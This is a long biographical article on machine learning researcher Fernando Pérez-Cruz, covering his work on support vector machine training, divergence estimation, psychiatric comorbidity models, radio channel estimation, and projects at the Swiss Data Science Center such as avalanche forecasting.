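# Fernando Pérez-Cruz: a career from signal processing and machine learning to the Bank for International Settlements

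## Who is Fernando Pérez-Cruz, and how did he come to machine learning?

Fernando Pérez-Cruz is a Spanish machine learning researcher and a senior adviser at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that central banks own and use as a bank, research centre and meeting place. The BIS page *Fernando Perez-Cruz* lists him in the management of the bank's Monetary and Economic Department, as an adviser on innovation. He also holds a professorial title in computer science at ETH Zurich. He trained as a telecommunications engineer and came to machine learning through the problem of recovering digital symbols from a signal distorted in transmission.

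The dates up to 2014 in the table below come from Pérez-Cruz's *Curriculum Vitae*, which he last updated around 2015. The later dates come from the page *Fernando Perez-Cruz* by the Swiss Data Science Center (SDSC), which EPFL and ETH Zurich founded. The centre's data scientists work with researchers, companies and public bodies.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1996 | First degrees, University of Seville |
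| 1996–2000 | Doctoral student, Technical University of Madrid |
| 1998–2001 | Teaching assistant, University of Alcalá |
| 2001–2003 | Assistant professor, University Carlos III in Madrid |
| 2003–2005 | Postdoctoral fellow, Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, University College London |
| 2006–2013 | Associate professor, University Carlos III in Madrid |
| 2006–2009 | Visiting professor and Marie Curie Fellow, Princeton University |
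| 2013–2014 | Machine learning researcher, Amazon |
| From 2014 | Member of the technical staff, Bell Labs |
| 2018–2023 | Chief Data Scientist, SDSC (from 2022 also Deputy Executive Director) |
| 2023 or later | Head of machine learning research and AI at the company Spiden |
| Present | Senior adviser, BIS; titular professor, ETH Zurich |

Pérez-Cruz was also an associate professor of computer science at Stevens Institute of Technology, according to his 2022 speaker biography for AMLD, a machine learning conference at EPFL. The post is undated, but it probably falls after 2015 because his CV doesn't list it.

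### Seville and Madrid

Pérez-Cruz completed his bachelor's and master's degrees at Seville in September 1996 and began his doctorate in Madrid two months later. He finished it in December 2000 with a thesis on "Adaptive and Reduced Complexity Support Vector Machines". All these degrees are in "Telecommunication Engineering" on his CV but in "Electrical Engineering" in the later biographies. The difference seems to be a matter of translation, since he describes the Seville degree as electrical and electronic engineering in signal processing and communications.

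During his doctorate he also did industry-funded applied work, including a European project with the research arm of the telephone company Telefónica and a video encoder for Teldat. From October 1998 he taught data transmission and laboratory classes in circuits and signals at Alcalá, outside Madrid. In February 2001 he became an assistant professor at Carlos III, where he taught digital communications to undergraduates and neural networks to doctoral students. He left for London in October 2003.

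His first publications suggest that he came to machine learning from signal processing. The earliest, from April 1998, concern equalisers for nonlinear channels. A conference paper on support vector methods followed in June, and in 1999 he and three colleagues presented a new way of training support vector machines.

### Channel equalisation as a classification problem

Channel equalisation means recovering transmitted symbols from the received signal. Suppose each symbol is either +1 or −1. Because the channel has limited bandwidth, each symbol spreads over several time intervals and overlaps its neighbours, which engineers call inter-symbol interference. Amplifiers and converters add nonlinear distortion, and the signal also picks up noise.

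A channel from one of his later papers shows the difficulty. Caro, Pérez-Cruz and Murillo-Fuentes, in *Gaussian Processes for Regression in Channel Equalization* (2006), simulated a radio link in which the received sample at time $t$ is

$$x(t) = 0.3482\,b(t) + 0.8704\,b(t-1) + 0.3482\,b(t-2) + \text{noise}$$

where $b$ stands for the transmitted symbols and the receiver wants the middle one, $b(t-1)$. If that symbol is +1 and both neighbours are +1 too, the receiver gets about 1.57. If both neighbours are −1, it gets only 0.17. The mirror-image case, a −1 between two +1s, produces −0.17. So in the worst case a gap of 0.35 separates the two possible answers, and modest noise will close it.

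The receiver can do better by using several samples together. In this experiment it used four consecutive samples, so each observation is a point in four-dimensional space. Six transmitted symbols influence those four samples, so without noise there are 2⁶ = 64 possible points, 32 for each answer. Noise spreads each point into a cloud. Equalisation then means drawing a boundary between the +1 clouds and the −1 clouds. The receiver places this boundary using a training sequence, whose symbols are known in advance. This is a standard classification problem, in which labelled examples are used to assign new points to a class.

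Engineers had traditionally used a linear equaliser, which multiplies the samples by fixed weights, adds them up and takes the sign of the result. This produces a flat boundary between the clouds, although the best boundary is generally curved. On the channel above, Caro and colleagues found that the linear equaliser trained on four-sample inputs got more than one symbol in a hundred wrong even with very little noise. Neural networks could draw curved boundaries, but they needed long training sequences, which take up wireless bandwidth that could have carried data.

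### Support vector machines and kernels

The support vector machine was a strong candidate for this job around 2000. It separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin between them. To get curved boundaries, it uses a kernel, a similarity function that takes the place of the inner product in a linear method. Deep neural networks have since replaced support vector machines in most applications, and they appear in much of Pérez-Cruz's later work.

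Three points on a line show how this works. Two points of class +1 lie at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$, and one point of class −1 lies at $x = 0$, so no single threshold separates the classes. Mapping each $x$ to the pair $(x, x^2)$ puts the two positive points at height 4 and the negative one at height 0. A horizontal line at height 2 then separates them with a margin 4 wide, the widest possible. On the original line, this straight boundary becomes two thresholds, at $-\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$.

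With the kernel, there is no need to compute the pairs. The inner product of the images of two points $x$ and $z$ is $xz + x^2z^2$, and a method that needs only inner products can use this formula directly. This also works when the new space has a huge or even infinite number of dimensions. Statisticians had used such functions since the 1950s, but according to *A primer on kernel methods* (2004), Boser and colleagues were the first to use the feature-space view to design new algorithms, in 1992, and this led to the support vector machine.

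Real classes overlap, so the machine has to tolerate some errors. Write $y_i$ for the label of sample $i$, $\phi(x_i)$ for its image in the new space, and $w$ and $b$ for the direction and offset of the boundary. The shortfall of a sample is

$$u_i = 1 - y_i\,(\phi(x_i)^\top w + b)$$

A negative $u_i$ means that the sample lies safely on its own side, beyond the margin. A value between 0 and 1 means that it lies inside the margin but on the correct side, and a value above 1 means that it lies on the wrong side. Training minimises

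$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(u_i, 0)$$

The first term keeps the margin wide. The second charges for shortfalls, at a price $C$ that the user chooses.

### Training by re-weighted least squares

Finding that minimum took a lot of computation. The usual method was quadratic programming, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, and the problem grows with the square of the number of samples. Platt's *Using Analytic QP and Sparseness to Speed Training of Support Vector Machines* reduces the work by splitting the problem into the smallest possible pieces and solving each by formula. Pérez-Cruz, working with Ángel Navia-Vázquez and Antonio Artés-Rodríguez of Carlos III, avoided quadratic programming altogether. Their method, iterative re-weighted least squares (IRWLS), turns training into a series of least-squares problems, which engineers had long known how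 to solve.

The penalty $C\max(u,0)$ is a straight ramp, while least squares requires a parabola. So at the current solution the method replaces each sample's ramp by a parabola $\tfrac{1}{2}a_iu_i^2$, plus a constant, with the same slope at that point. The ramp has slope $C$ and the parabola has slope $a_iu_i$, which gives the weight:

$$a_i = \begin{cases} 0, & u_i < 0 \\ C/u_i, & u_i > 0 \end{cases}$$

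With $C = 10$, a sample with a shortfall of 2 gets a weight of 5, one with a shortfall of 0.5 gets a weight of 20, and one beyond the margin gets a weight of 0. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Set every $u_i$ to 1, so that every sample starts with weight $C$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_iu_i^2$. This takes one linear system:

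$$\begin{pmatrix} H + D_a^{-1} & y \\ y^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \alpha \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{1} \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

3. Compute the new shortfalls, and from them the new weights.
4. Go back to step 2 until the solution stops changing.

Here $H$ holds the kernel values, $H_{ij} = y_iy_jk(x_i,x_j)$, $D_a$ is the diagonal matrix of weights, and $\alpha_i$ measures how much sample $i$ contributes to the boundary. Samples with zero weight drop out of the system, so it shrinks during training. The first pass alone gives the least-squares support vector machine, which also penalises samples for lying too far on the correct side. The re-weighting in later passes removes that penalty.

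In *Fast Training of Support Vector Classifiers*, a paper for the 2000 NIPS machine learning conference, Pérez-Cruz, Alarcón-Diana and colleagues tested the method's speed against SVMlight, Thorsten Joachims's program, which they considered the fastest available. They first replaced only the optimiser inside SVMlight. On a data set of 2,175 samples, this cut the total time from 71 to 25 seconds in the best case. On another, of 4,781 samples, the time barely fell (from 21.3 to 20.7 seconds with the smallest working set), because computing the kernel took up most of it.

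They then wrote a complete program, SVCradit. For the largest data set, with 32,562 samples, the full kernel matrix would have had about a billion entries, and the test machine had 128 megabytes of memory. Like SVMlight, therefore, SVCradit solved the problem in chunks. Some of the results, in seconds:

| Data set | Samples | C | SVCradit | SVMlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 9 | 32,562 | 1 | 1,093 | 1,097 |
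| Web 7 | 24,693 | 5 | 158 | 125 |
| Gauss-M | 4,000 | 1 | 12.7 | 48.3 |
| Gauss-M | 4,000 | 100 | 61.7 | 3,053 |
| Banana | 4,900 | 316.2 | 22.5 | 1,787 |

The largest speed gains all came at high $C$, and least squares probably explains only part of them. SVMlight filled each chunk with the samples that had the largest errors, which can make the solution oscillate at high $C$. SVCradit chose mostly at random among the samples that still violated the stopping conditions. On the two largest data sets, SVMlight was as fast as SVCradit or faster. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues called SVCradit the fastest solver, but they published no timings against Platt's method.

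### The convergence proof

After the early papers, nobody had yet properly shown that the repetition must end at the support vector machine's solution. Pérez-Cruz, Bousoño-Calzón and Artés-Rodríguez (2004) set out to prove this in *Convergence of the IRWLS procedure to the Support Vector Machine solution*, which appeared in the journal *Neural Computation* in January 2005. They thanked Chih-Jen Lin for pointing out weaknesses in their previous proofs.

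Samples with zero weight cause the problem. For a sample with a positive shortfall, the parabola lies on or above the true penalty everywhere, so lowering the parabola also lowers the penalty. A sample beyond the margin has zero weight and no parabola, so the next linear system leaves it out. The solution may then put that sample back over the margin, which adds a penalty the system did not include, and the true objective can go up.

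The remedy is to shorten the step. If a sample sits at $u = -1$ and the full step would carry it to $u = 3$, the algorithm goes only a quarter of the way, to $u = 0$. With several such samples, the one that reaches the margin first decides:

$$\eta = \min_i \frac{u_i^{\text{old}}}{u_i^{\text{old}} - u_i^{\text{new}}}$$

If the full step gives a lower objective anyway, the algorithm takes it. The proof also needs a penalty without the kink at $u = 0$, so the paper rounds it off over a width of $1/K$. The weight there becomes $KC$ instead of growing without limit, and a sample that has returned to the margin counts again in the next round.

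With these two changes, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues showed that the objective falls at every step until the procedure stops, and that it stops only at the minimum of the rounded problem. They usually set $K$ between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, where the solution hardly changed. Full steps worked in most iterations, which explains why the original version had worked in practice without a proof. The argument extends to other convex penalties if a suitable parabola can be found, but it fails for non-convex ones.

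Pérez-Cruz and Artés-Rodríguez (2004), in *Speeding up the IRWLS convergence to the SVM solution*, used the analysis to derive two further modifications and reported training two to eight times faster than with the standard procedure. *Iteratively-Reweighted Least-Squares Fitting of Support Vector Machines* (2017), by other researchers, derives algorithms of this kind from a general principle called majorization–minimization, in which each step minimises a simpler function that lies above the true one and touches it at the current point. The parabolas meet these conditions for every sample with a positive shortfall.

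### Back to signals: the 2004 review

Least squares also appealed to communications engineers because channels change during a message, and receivers commonly track them with recursive least squares, a filter that updates its weights as each sample arrives. In *Adaptive SVC for nonlinear channel equalization*, a 2002 conference paper, Pérez-Cruz and Artes-Rodriguez built a support vector classifier that adapts in a similar way. They treated the margin and the penalty $C$ as measures of how relevant each sample still is, and used the re-weighted method to optimise the result. The paper applied the adaptive approach named in his thesis title to the problem he had started from.

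He and the machine learning researcher Olivier Bousquet set out the wider programme of applying kernel methods to signal processing in a 2003 conference overview, *Kernel Methods and Their Applications to Signal Processing*. They followed it with a longer review in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, *Kernel methods and their potential use in signal processing* (Perez-Cruz and Bousquet, 2004), where they wrote that kernels yield nonlinear algorithms from linear ones "in a simple and elegant manner". This was useful because signal processing had plenty of linear procedures, but many of its problems were nonlinear. The review surveyed the methods and their existing applications, and offered guidelines for further work.

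Between 2002 and 2004, he published papers applying support vector methods to channel estimation in radio systems with several antennas. He also used these methods outside radio communications, in papers on drug concentrations, the volatility of financial series and the insolvency of insurance companies.

The approach had a weakness in equalisation that he would soon document. A support vector machine needs its kernel width and $C$ set in advance. The usual way to find them is cross-validation, which repeatedly trains and tests on parts of the data and needs training sequences too long to be practical for a wireless receiver. When Caro and colleagues gave their equalisers 50 training symbols and lengthened the input from four samples to eight, the support vector machine got worse, while the Gaussian process improved. Gaussian processes, which Pérez-Cruz had taken up by 2005, learn such settings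 from the training data.

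## What did he research abroad and as an associate professor in Madrid?

Pérez-Cruz made his first research visits while he was still an assistant professor in Madrid. According to his CV, he worked at the New York office of BIOWulf Technologies from August to October 2001. He spent the summer of 2002 at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen and returned in April 2004 and October 2005. He is also a co-inventor, with Jason Weston, André Elisseeff and Bernhard Schölkopf, on four US patents on feature selection, the task of picking out the few measured variables that a classifier needs. Isabelle Guyon is a co-inventor on three of them. The patents probably go back to these early visits, though the CV doesn't connect them.

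In October 2003 he moved to the Gatsby Unit in London on a Fulbright fellowship from the Spanish education ministry, and he stayed until December 2005. By then he had taken up Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty along with each prediction. This is useful in a receiver, because an error-correcting decoder works better when it is given the probability of each symbol, such as a 99% chance that one is +1 and only a 51% chance that another is. In 2010 he, Pablo Olmos and Juan José Murillo-Fuentes published a method that passes such probabilities from the equaliser to the decoder.

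In October 2006 he became an associate professor at Carlos III and also started as a visiting professor at Princeton, on a European Union Marie Curie fellowship that ran until October 2009. With Miguel Rodrigues and Sergio Verdú he worked on precoding, in which a transmitter with several antennas mixes and weights its data streams before sending them. The classical solution gives the strongest channels the most power, but it assumes Gaussian signals, and real radios send symbols from a small fixed set. Once a strong channel delivers +1 and −1 almost without error, extra power there helps very little. In 2010 they published a paper on the best linear precoder for arbitrary signals.

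### Measuring the distance between two distributions

At Princeton, Pérez-Cruz also worked alone on a statistical problem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For densities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D(P\|Q) = \int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

This is the average log ratio over points drawn from $P$. It is zero only if the distributions are the same, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value. In practice one often has only samples from each distribution. Most methods first estimated the two densities and put them into the formula, but estimating a whole density is harder than estimating one number. Pérez-Cruz showed in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Estimation of Continuous Distributions* (2008) that estimating the divergence doesn't require good density estimates.

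Take $n$ points from $P$ and $m$ points from $Q$, in $d$ dimensions. For each point $x_i$ from $P$, let $r_k(x_i)$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other $P$ points, and $s_k(x_i)$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the $Q$ points. The estimate is

$$\hat D_k(P\|Q) = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{s_k(x_i)}{r_k(x_i)} + \log\frac{m}{n-1}$$

The conference paper prints the ratio upside down, but its density formulas give the order used here. The formula comes from a crude density estimate. If the nearest neighbour is at distance $r$, one of the other $n-1$ points lies in a ball of radius $r$, so the density is roughly $1/(n-1)$ divided by the ball's volume. Dividing the estimate for $p$ by the one for $q$ cancels the constants and leaves only distances and sample sizes.

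A small example in one dimension, with $k=1$, has $P$ points at 0, 1 and 3 and $Q$ points at 4, 6 and 7.

| Point from P | Nearest other P point (r) | Nearest Q point (s) | s/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The logarithms of the ratios add up to log 6 = 1.79, and a third of that is 0.60. The correction log(3/2) adds 0.41, so the estimate is 1.00 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the $Q$ points are mixed in with the $P$ points, at −0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, the estimate drops to −0.52. A true divergence can't be negative, so three points are too few for an accurate value.

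The estimate does converge as the number of points grows, even though the density estimates inside it don't. The density estimate at $x$ depends on how far a ball around $x$ must grow to reach the first sample point. This is like waiting for a bus when buses arrive at random, and the ratio of the true density to the estimated one, $p(x)/\hat p_1(x)$, tends to an exponential distribution with mean 1. More data makes the ball smaller but leaves the ratio just as random. Even in a very large sample, the true density is more than twice the estimate about 14% of the time.

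The proof splits the estimate into three averages:

$$\hat D_k = \frac1n\sum_i\log\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} - \frac1n\sum_i\log\frac{p(x_i)}{\hat p_k(x_i)} + \frac1n\sum_i\log\frac{q(x_i)}{\hat q_k(x_i)}$$

The first tends to the true divergence. For $k=1$ the second and third both tend to −0.5772 (minus the Euler–Mascheroni constant), so they cancel. The paper also has a one-dimensional estimator, which uses the gaps between sorted samples. Its constants leave a remainder of exactly 1, which is then subtracted.

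Earlier researchers had proved convergence in mean square, under regularity conditions on the densities. Pérez-Cruz's theorem states that the estimate converges almost surely (with probability 1) without those conditions. His proof passes quickly over one step, where it applies the law of large numbers to the second and third averages. The terms in these averages depend on one another because they share sample points, but the ordinary version of the law assumes independence. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, Zhao and Lai later worked out how fast the bias and variance of this type of estimator shrink, and showed that its rate is asymptotically the best possible.

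The estimate is generally biased for finite samples. Where $P$ is dense and $Q$ is thin, the nearest $Q$ point is too far away for the limiting behaviour to hold. The bias disappears when the two distributions are identical, which makes the method useful for deciding whether two samples have the same source. Pérez-Cruz tried the method on images of handwritten twos and threes with 784 pixels each. The estimated divergence levelled off at around 260 nats, but he didn't believe that figure because he had only about 7,000 images of each digit. In a companion paper, *Estimation of Information Theoretic Measures for Continuous Random Variables* (2008), the test with $k=1$ made errors in only 1% of cases with five images per digit, compared with 34% for a leading kernel-based test. With ten or more images, none of the tests made errors.

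The companion paper extends the method to entropy and to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For detecting whether two variables were dependent, setting $k$ to half the sample size worked as well as a kernel test and clearly better than $k=1$. With such a large $k$, the estimate never converges to the true value, but it varies much less from sample to sample.

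### Hidden factors behind psychiatric disorders

After Princeton, Pérez-Cruz headed the Signal Theory and Communications Department at Carlos III from 2010 to 2012. From May to August 2012 he visited the New York State Psychiatric Institute, where Carlos Blanco worked. With Blanco and two doctoral students, Francisco Ruiz and Isabel Valera, he studied comorbidity, the tendency of disorders to occur together in the same person.

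Ruiz, Valera and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian nonparametric comorbidity analysis of psychiatric disorders*, used data from the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions. The survey's first wave, in 2001–2002, consisted of interviews with 43,093 people chosen to represent the US adult population, with 2,991 entries recorded for each. Blanco and others had earlier applied factor analysis to 20 disorders in this survey. Factor analysis requires the number of factors to be set in advance and assumes Gaussian data, although a diagnosis is a yes or a no. Ruiz, Valera and colleagues removed both restrictions by using a Bayesian nonparametric model, which infers the number of hidden causes from the data.

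The model uses the Indian buffet process, in which customers walk past an endless row of dishes. Here the customers are survey respondents and the dishes are hidden factors. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, $\alpha$ on average. Customer $n$ takes each dish already tried with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then adds $\alpha/n$ new dishes on average. Popular dishes therefore stay popular, and new ones become rarer but never run out. With $\alpha=1$, the value in the study, the expected total after 43,093 customers is about eleven dishes. This is only a starting assumption, which the diagnoses can raise or lower.

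Each factor then multiplies the odds of each disorder by an amount the model learns for that pair. Suppose someone with no factors has a 5% chance of a disorder, or odds of 1 to 19. A factor that multiplies the odds by six raises them to 6 to 19, or a 24% chance, and a second factor multiplies them again.

The team fitted the model with Gibbs sampling, which changes one variable at a time. The algorithm calculates the probability that a person has a factor from how common the factor is among everyone else and how well it would explain that person's diagnoses. It then switches the factor on or off at random with that probability. It also tries out new factors and removes any that nobody has any longer. In a test on 200 noisy images made from four basic pictures, the algorithm went up to eleven factors before settling on the correct four.

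On the survey, the team ran the sampler on 3,500 people first and then extended it to everyone. It found three factors.

| Factor | Disorders it makes more likely | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| General | All 20, perhaps personality disorders most | 7.5% |
| Externalising | Substance use disorders, antisocial personality disorder | 3.3% |
| Internalising | Mood and anxiety disorders | 2.3% |

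Psychiatrists already knew the externalising and internalising groups from earlier studies, so finding them again is some evidence that the method works. It is less clear how the factors relate to each other. Ruiz and colleagues found them nearly independent, with 0.28% of people having both the general and the externalising factor, against the 0.25% expected by chance. The earlier factor analysis of the same disorders had produced correlated factors. The general factor may absorb risk that would otherwise appear as a correlation between the other two, and the model also assumes independence from the start.

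A second analysis in the same paper showed that the data can outweigh that assumption. It used the 52 diagnostic criteria for seven personality disorders and found ten factors, most of them strongly correlated. The factor for paranoid personality disorder had the closest links to the others. But the number of factors didn't depend only on the data. The team used a faster approximate algorithm with a limit of 25 factors, chose its starting point carefully because a random one would have given poor solutions, and kept only factors that more than 50 people had. They judged one of the remaining ten to be spurious.

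### Prediction and causes

In the first paper from this project, *Bayesian Nonparametric Modeling of Suicide Attempts* (2012), Ruiz and colleagues started with the 13,670 respondents who had reported a period of low mood. They chose the 20 questions that had the highest mutual information with the question about suicide attempts, and trained the model on 500 people. It found seven factors, which they checked on about 9,500 others.

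Two of the factors separated the risk groups well. The check group consisted of people whose data was not used to fit the model. In that group, 0.87% of the 6,574 people who had the third factor and lacked the fourth had attempted suicide, compared with 62% of the 297 with the opposite pattern. But the chosen questions included whether a person had thought about suicide or had wanted to die, so part of the result is close to restating the answers to those questions.

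The paper describes the factors as "hidden causes", but the model can only show which answers occur together. If depression and alcohol dependence often occur together, a shared vulnerability could be the reason, or drinking could bring on the depression. The model would find the same factor in either case, because both would produce the same table of diagnoses. Timing might help to distinguish the two explanations, but the team used only one wave of interviews, in which people reported their symptoms and past attempts together.

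Some factors partly reflect the questionnaire's design, because interviewers skipped questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant and the model treated "blank" as an answer. The third factor mostly represents blanks, along with "no" answers to several questions about suicidal thoughts and hospital care. It's a useful sign of low risk, but skipping questions wouldn't lower a person's risk.

Later researchers also used the survey's second wave, from 2004–2005. *Identification of suicide attempt risk factors* (2021) drew on both waves and more than 2,500 questions to look for predictors of future attempts. These predictors came before the attempts but did not necessarily cause them. *Analyzing Brain Circuits in Population Neuroscience* (2019) describes the method, the Indian buffet process, as an elegant way to model comorbidity, but notes that studies of brain connections had not yet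 used it much.

### Separating transmitters on a shared channel

The same mathematics applies to a problem in radio. Several devices transmit on one channel, each starting and stopping at any time, and the receivers pick up the sum of their signals. The transmitters are now the hidden factors, and moments in time replace the survey respondents. Each transmitter is on or off at a given moment, and nobody knows beforehand how many transmitters there are.

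Radio adds two complications. A transmitter that is on now will probably still be on a moment later, so the model uses a version of the buffet process in which each factor has one probability of switching on and another of staying on. Echoes also make each symbol overlap with later ones, the inter-symbol interference that Pérez-Cruz had studied as a doctoral student. The received signal at time $t$ is

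$$y_t = \sum_{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_m^{\ell}\,x_{(t-\ell+1)m} + \text{noise}$$

Here $x_{tm}$ is the symbol from transmitter $m$ at time $t$ (zero if the transmitter is off), $h_m^\ell$ describes how that transmitter's signal reaches each antenna with a delay of $\ell-1$ steps, and $L$ is the length of the channel's memory. The model has to infer the symbols, the channel and the number of transmitters together, without a training sequence.

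The older algorithm for such models tracks every possible recent history of each transmitter. With four possible symbols plus "off", and a memory of five steps, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 histories per transmitter. *Infinite Factorial Dynamical Model* (Valera, Ruiz and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with a method that follows a few thousand particles, each a complete guess about what all the transmitters are doing. The algorithm extends the particles step by step and gives more weight to those that match the received signal. The computation it needs grows with the square of the memory length instead of exponentially.

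Valera and colleagues tested the model on a simulated Wi-Fi system in a real building, the Bell Labs office at Crawford Hill, with six transmitters and 12 receivers. The new method recovered every symbol from all six transmitters, for every memory length from one to five. The older method never fully recovered more than three, and it inferred between 8 and 11 transmitters because it often split one device into several. They also applied the model to overlapping voices, the power use of household appliances and moving targets. In the target test, the average position error was 6.4 metres, against 5.9 metres for a version that was given the number of targets and the noise level in advance.

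*Infinite Factorial Finite State Machine for Blind Multiuser Channel Estimation* (Ruiz, Valera and colleagues, 2018) developed the radio application for networks of sensors and other machines. These devices send such short messages that setting up a connection for each message is wasteful. With 12 transmitters in the same simulated office, the new method recovered all 12, while the older one recovered at most 6. In one case the older method inferred 57 transmitters, none of which matched a real one.

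The algorithm is still some way from a working receiver. It needs the whole recording before it starts, took 30,000 iterations in the office test, and assumes that the channel stays constant. In a test with ten transmitters, it found the right number using 3,000 particles, but it recovered only eight of them and mixed the other two together. It needed 10,000 particles to separate all ten, so a user has to choose enough particles for the number of transmitters without knowing that number at the start.

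### Industry, students and conferences

According to his CV, Pérez-Cruz left his Madrid post in June 2013 and spent a year at Amazon as a machine learning researcher. The CV doesn't describe his work there. In July 2014 he joined Bell Labs, then part of Alcatel-Lucent, where his publications included work on locating devices from the strength of their radio signals. He kept a connection with Carlos III and listed it alongside Bell Labs as his affiliation on the 2015 paper with Valera.

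No dates are given for his post at Stevens Institute of Technology, but it had ended by 2018, when his biography in a paper by Ruiz and colleagues listed it among his past posts.

By 2018 Pérez-Cruz had supervised eight doctoral students. According to his web page *About me*, Ruiz held postdoctoral posts at Columbia and Cambridge and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. By 2018 Valera was leading the Probabilistic Learning Group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Olmos, who wrote his thesis at Seville, became an assistant professor at Carlos III. He and Pérez-Cruz published many papers on decoding error-correcting codes with approximate inference methods from machine learning.

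Pérez-Cruz also organised conferences in both of his fields. He was general chair of the IEEE Information Theory Workshop in Seville in September 2013, and his CV lists him in the same role for AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, in Cádiz in May 2016.

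## What did he do at the Swiss Data Science Center and ETH Zurich?

Pérez-Cruz became Chief Data Scientist of the SDSC in 2018, about a year after its launch in Bern. The centre is a strategic initiative of the ETH Domain, a largely state-financed group of EPFL, ETH Zurich and four research institutes. Olivier Verscheure, who had come from IBM Research, founded the centre and was its first director. EPFL's article on the launch, *Switzerland Launches a National Center for Data Science*, described getting data providers, computer scientists and subject experts to speak the same language as a main challenge of the field.

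The centre has offices in Zurich, Lausanne and Villigen, where the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) hosts a team that works on large research facilities. According to the centre's job advertisement *Senior Data Scientist*, data scientists on the research side work closely with researchers from universities and public bodies, and apply machine learning, statistics, image analysis, language processing or signal processing to their partners' problems.

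In its press release *11 Professorinnen und Professoren an den beiden ETH ernannt* (2021), the ETH Board, which supervises the ETH Domain, described Pérez-Cruz's job as leading and coordinating the centre's interdisciplinary research projects and supporting research across the ETH Domain, in fields such as personalised medicine, climate research, architecture and digital humanities. In 2022 he also became Deputy Executive Director, and he held both posts until 2023.

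### The title at ETH Zurich

In their biographies of him, the SDSC calls him a titular professor at ETH Zurich, the BIS an adjunct professor, and AMLD simply a professor. The first two titles are the same, since the ETH Board (2003) translates *Titularprofessor* as "adjunct professor" in its ordinance on the two universities. The Board gave him that title at its meeting of 3–4 March 2021, when he was already a lecturer in the computer science department.

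The title goes to people who already work in the ETH Domain in another role. The president of either university can propose lecturers, senior scientists and *Privatdozenten* (academics with a licence to teach their own subject) whose academic work is outstanding.

A full professor has a permanent post. Under the ETH Board's *ETH Professorial Ordinance* (2003), professors run their own professorship, teach and examine, supervise doctoral students, do research and help govern the university. As of 2020, full professors' basic salary ranged from 216,050 to 284,270 francs a year. The ordinance applies only to full, associate and assistant professors, so a titular professor doesn't get these duties or this salary from the title.

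The difference affects who can supervise a doctoral thesis. Any professor in the three regular ranks can do so. According to ETH Zurich's *Ordinance on the Doctorate at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Zurich* (2021), a titular professor needs the department's consent and must also either work full-time for ETH Zurich, work at a research institute of the ETH Domain, or hold a joint professorship with another Swiss university. A titular professor who takes a full-time job in industry would normally not qualify.

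### The range of projects

The SDSC lists 22 projects on his page. In the table, a project that belongs to two fields appears only under the first.

| Field | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 6 | Bridge design, room acoustics, wind tunnel measurements |
| Climate and environment | 5 | Avalanches, urban floods, Swiss lakes |
| Health and biomedicine | 4 | Multiple sclerosis, a new type of tomography |
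| Digital society | 3 | Parliamentary records, international trade |
| Physics | 2 | Fitting random models to data |
| Chemistry | 1 | Working out the structure of molecules |
| Large research facilities | 1 | Particle accelerators |

His publications from these years also cover fruit quality and the milk yield of dairy cows. Some continued his earlier work, such as a 2022 paper that used a Bayesian nonparametric model to find groups of illnesses that occur together in people with newly treated type 2 diabetes.

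Researchers also applied methods from one field in another. Semiramis, an architecture project, and a project on pedestrian bridges both used conditional autoencoders. These neural networks learn from example designs and can then propose new ones with the properties a designer asks for.

These were all team projects, and the page doesn't describe his part in each. The author lists are only a rough guide. He is eighth of nine authors on the main avalanche paper and fourth of five on the paper about image classifiers.

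### Forecasting avalanche danger

The WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research in Davos publishes a bulletin that rates the avalanche danger in each Swiss region from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). Its forecasters study measurements, snow simulations and observers' reports, then use their experience to choose a level. The DEAPSnow project, a collaboration between the institute and the SDSC, tried to predict the level from data alone. Cristina Pérez-Guillén and her colleagues published the main results in *Data-driven automated predictions of the avalanche danger level for dry-snow conditions in Switzerland* (2022).

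The team used more than 20 years of measurements from automatic weather stations at the altitudes where avalanches start to drive a physical simulation of how the layers in the snow cover develop. A dry slab avalanche usually starts when a weak layer fails under the snow above it, and ordinary weather measurements don't show that layer. The model's inputs therefore combined the weather with properties of the simulated snow.

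The model was a random forest, a collection of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether more than 30 centimetres of snow has fallen in three days. A single tree easily picks up accidental patterns in its training data. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the cases and chooses each question from a random subset of the variables, so many of the resulting errors cancel out when the trees vote. If 60 of 100 trees vote for level 3 and 40 for level 2, the forest predicts level 3.

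Choosing the training labels was harder, because nobody can measure a danger level directly. The team trained one forest on the levels published in the bulletin, some of which were probably wrong, and a second on a smaller set that had passed a quality check. The first predicted the correct level in 74–76% of cases and the second in 72–78%. For comparison, the official forecast agrees with the assessments of trained observers about 76% of the time.

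The forests did about as well as the human forecasters by this measure. But the "correct" level is a human judgement, so a forest that has learned the forecasters' habitual mistakes could score well against their bulletins.

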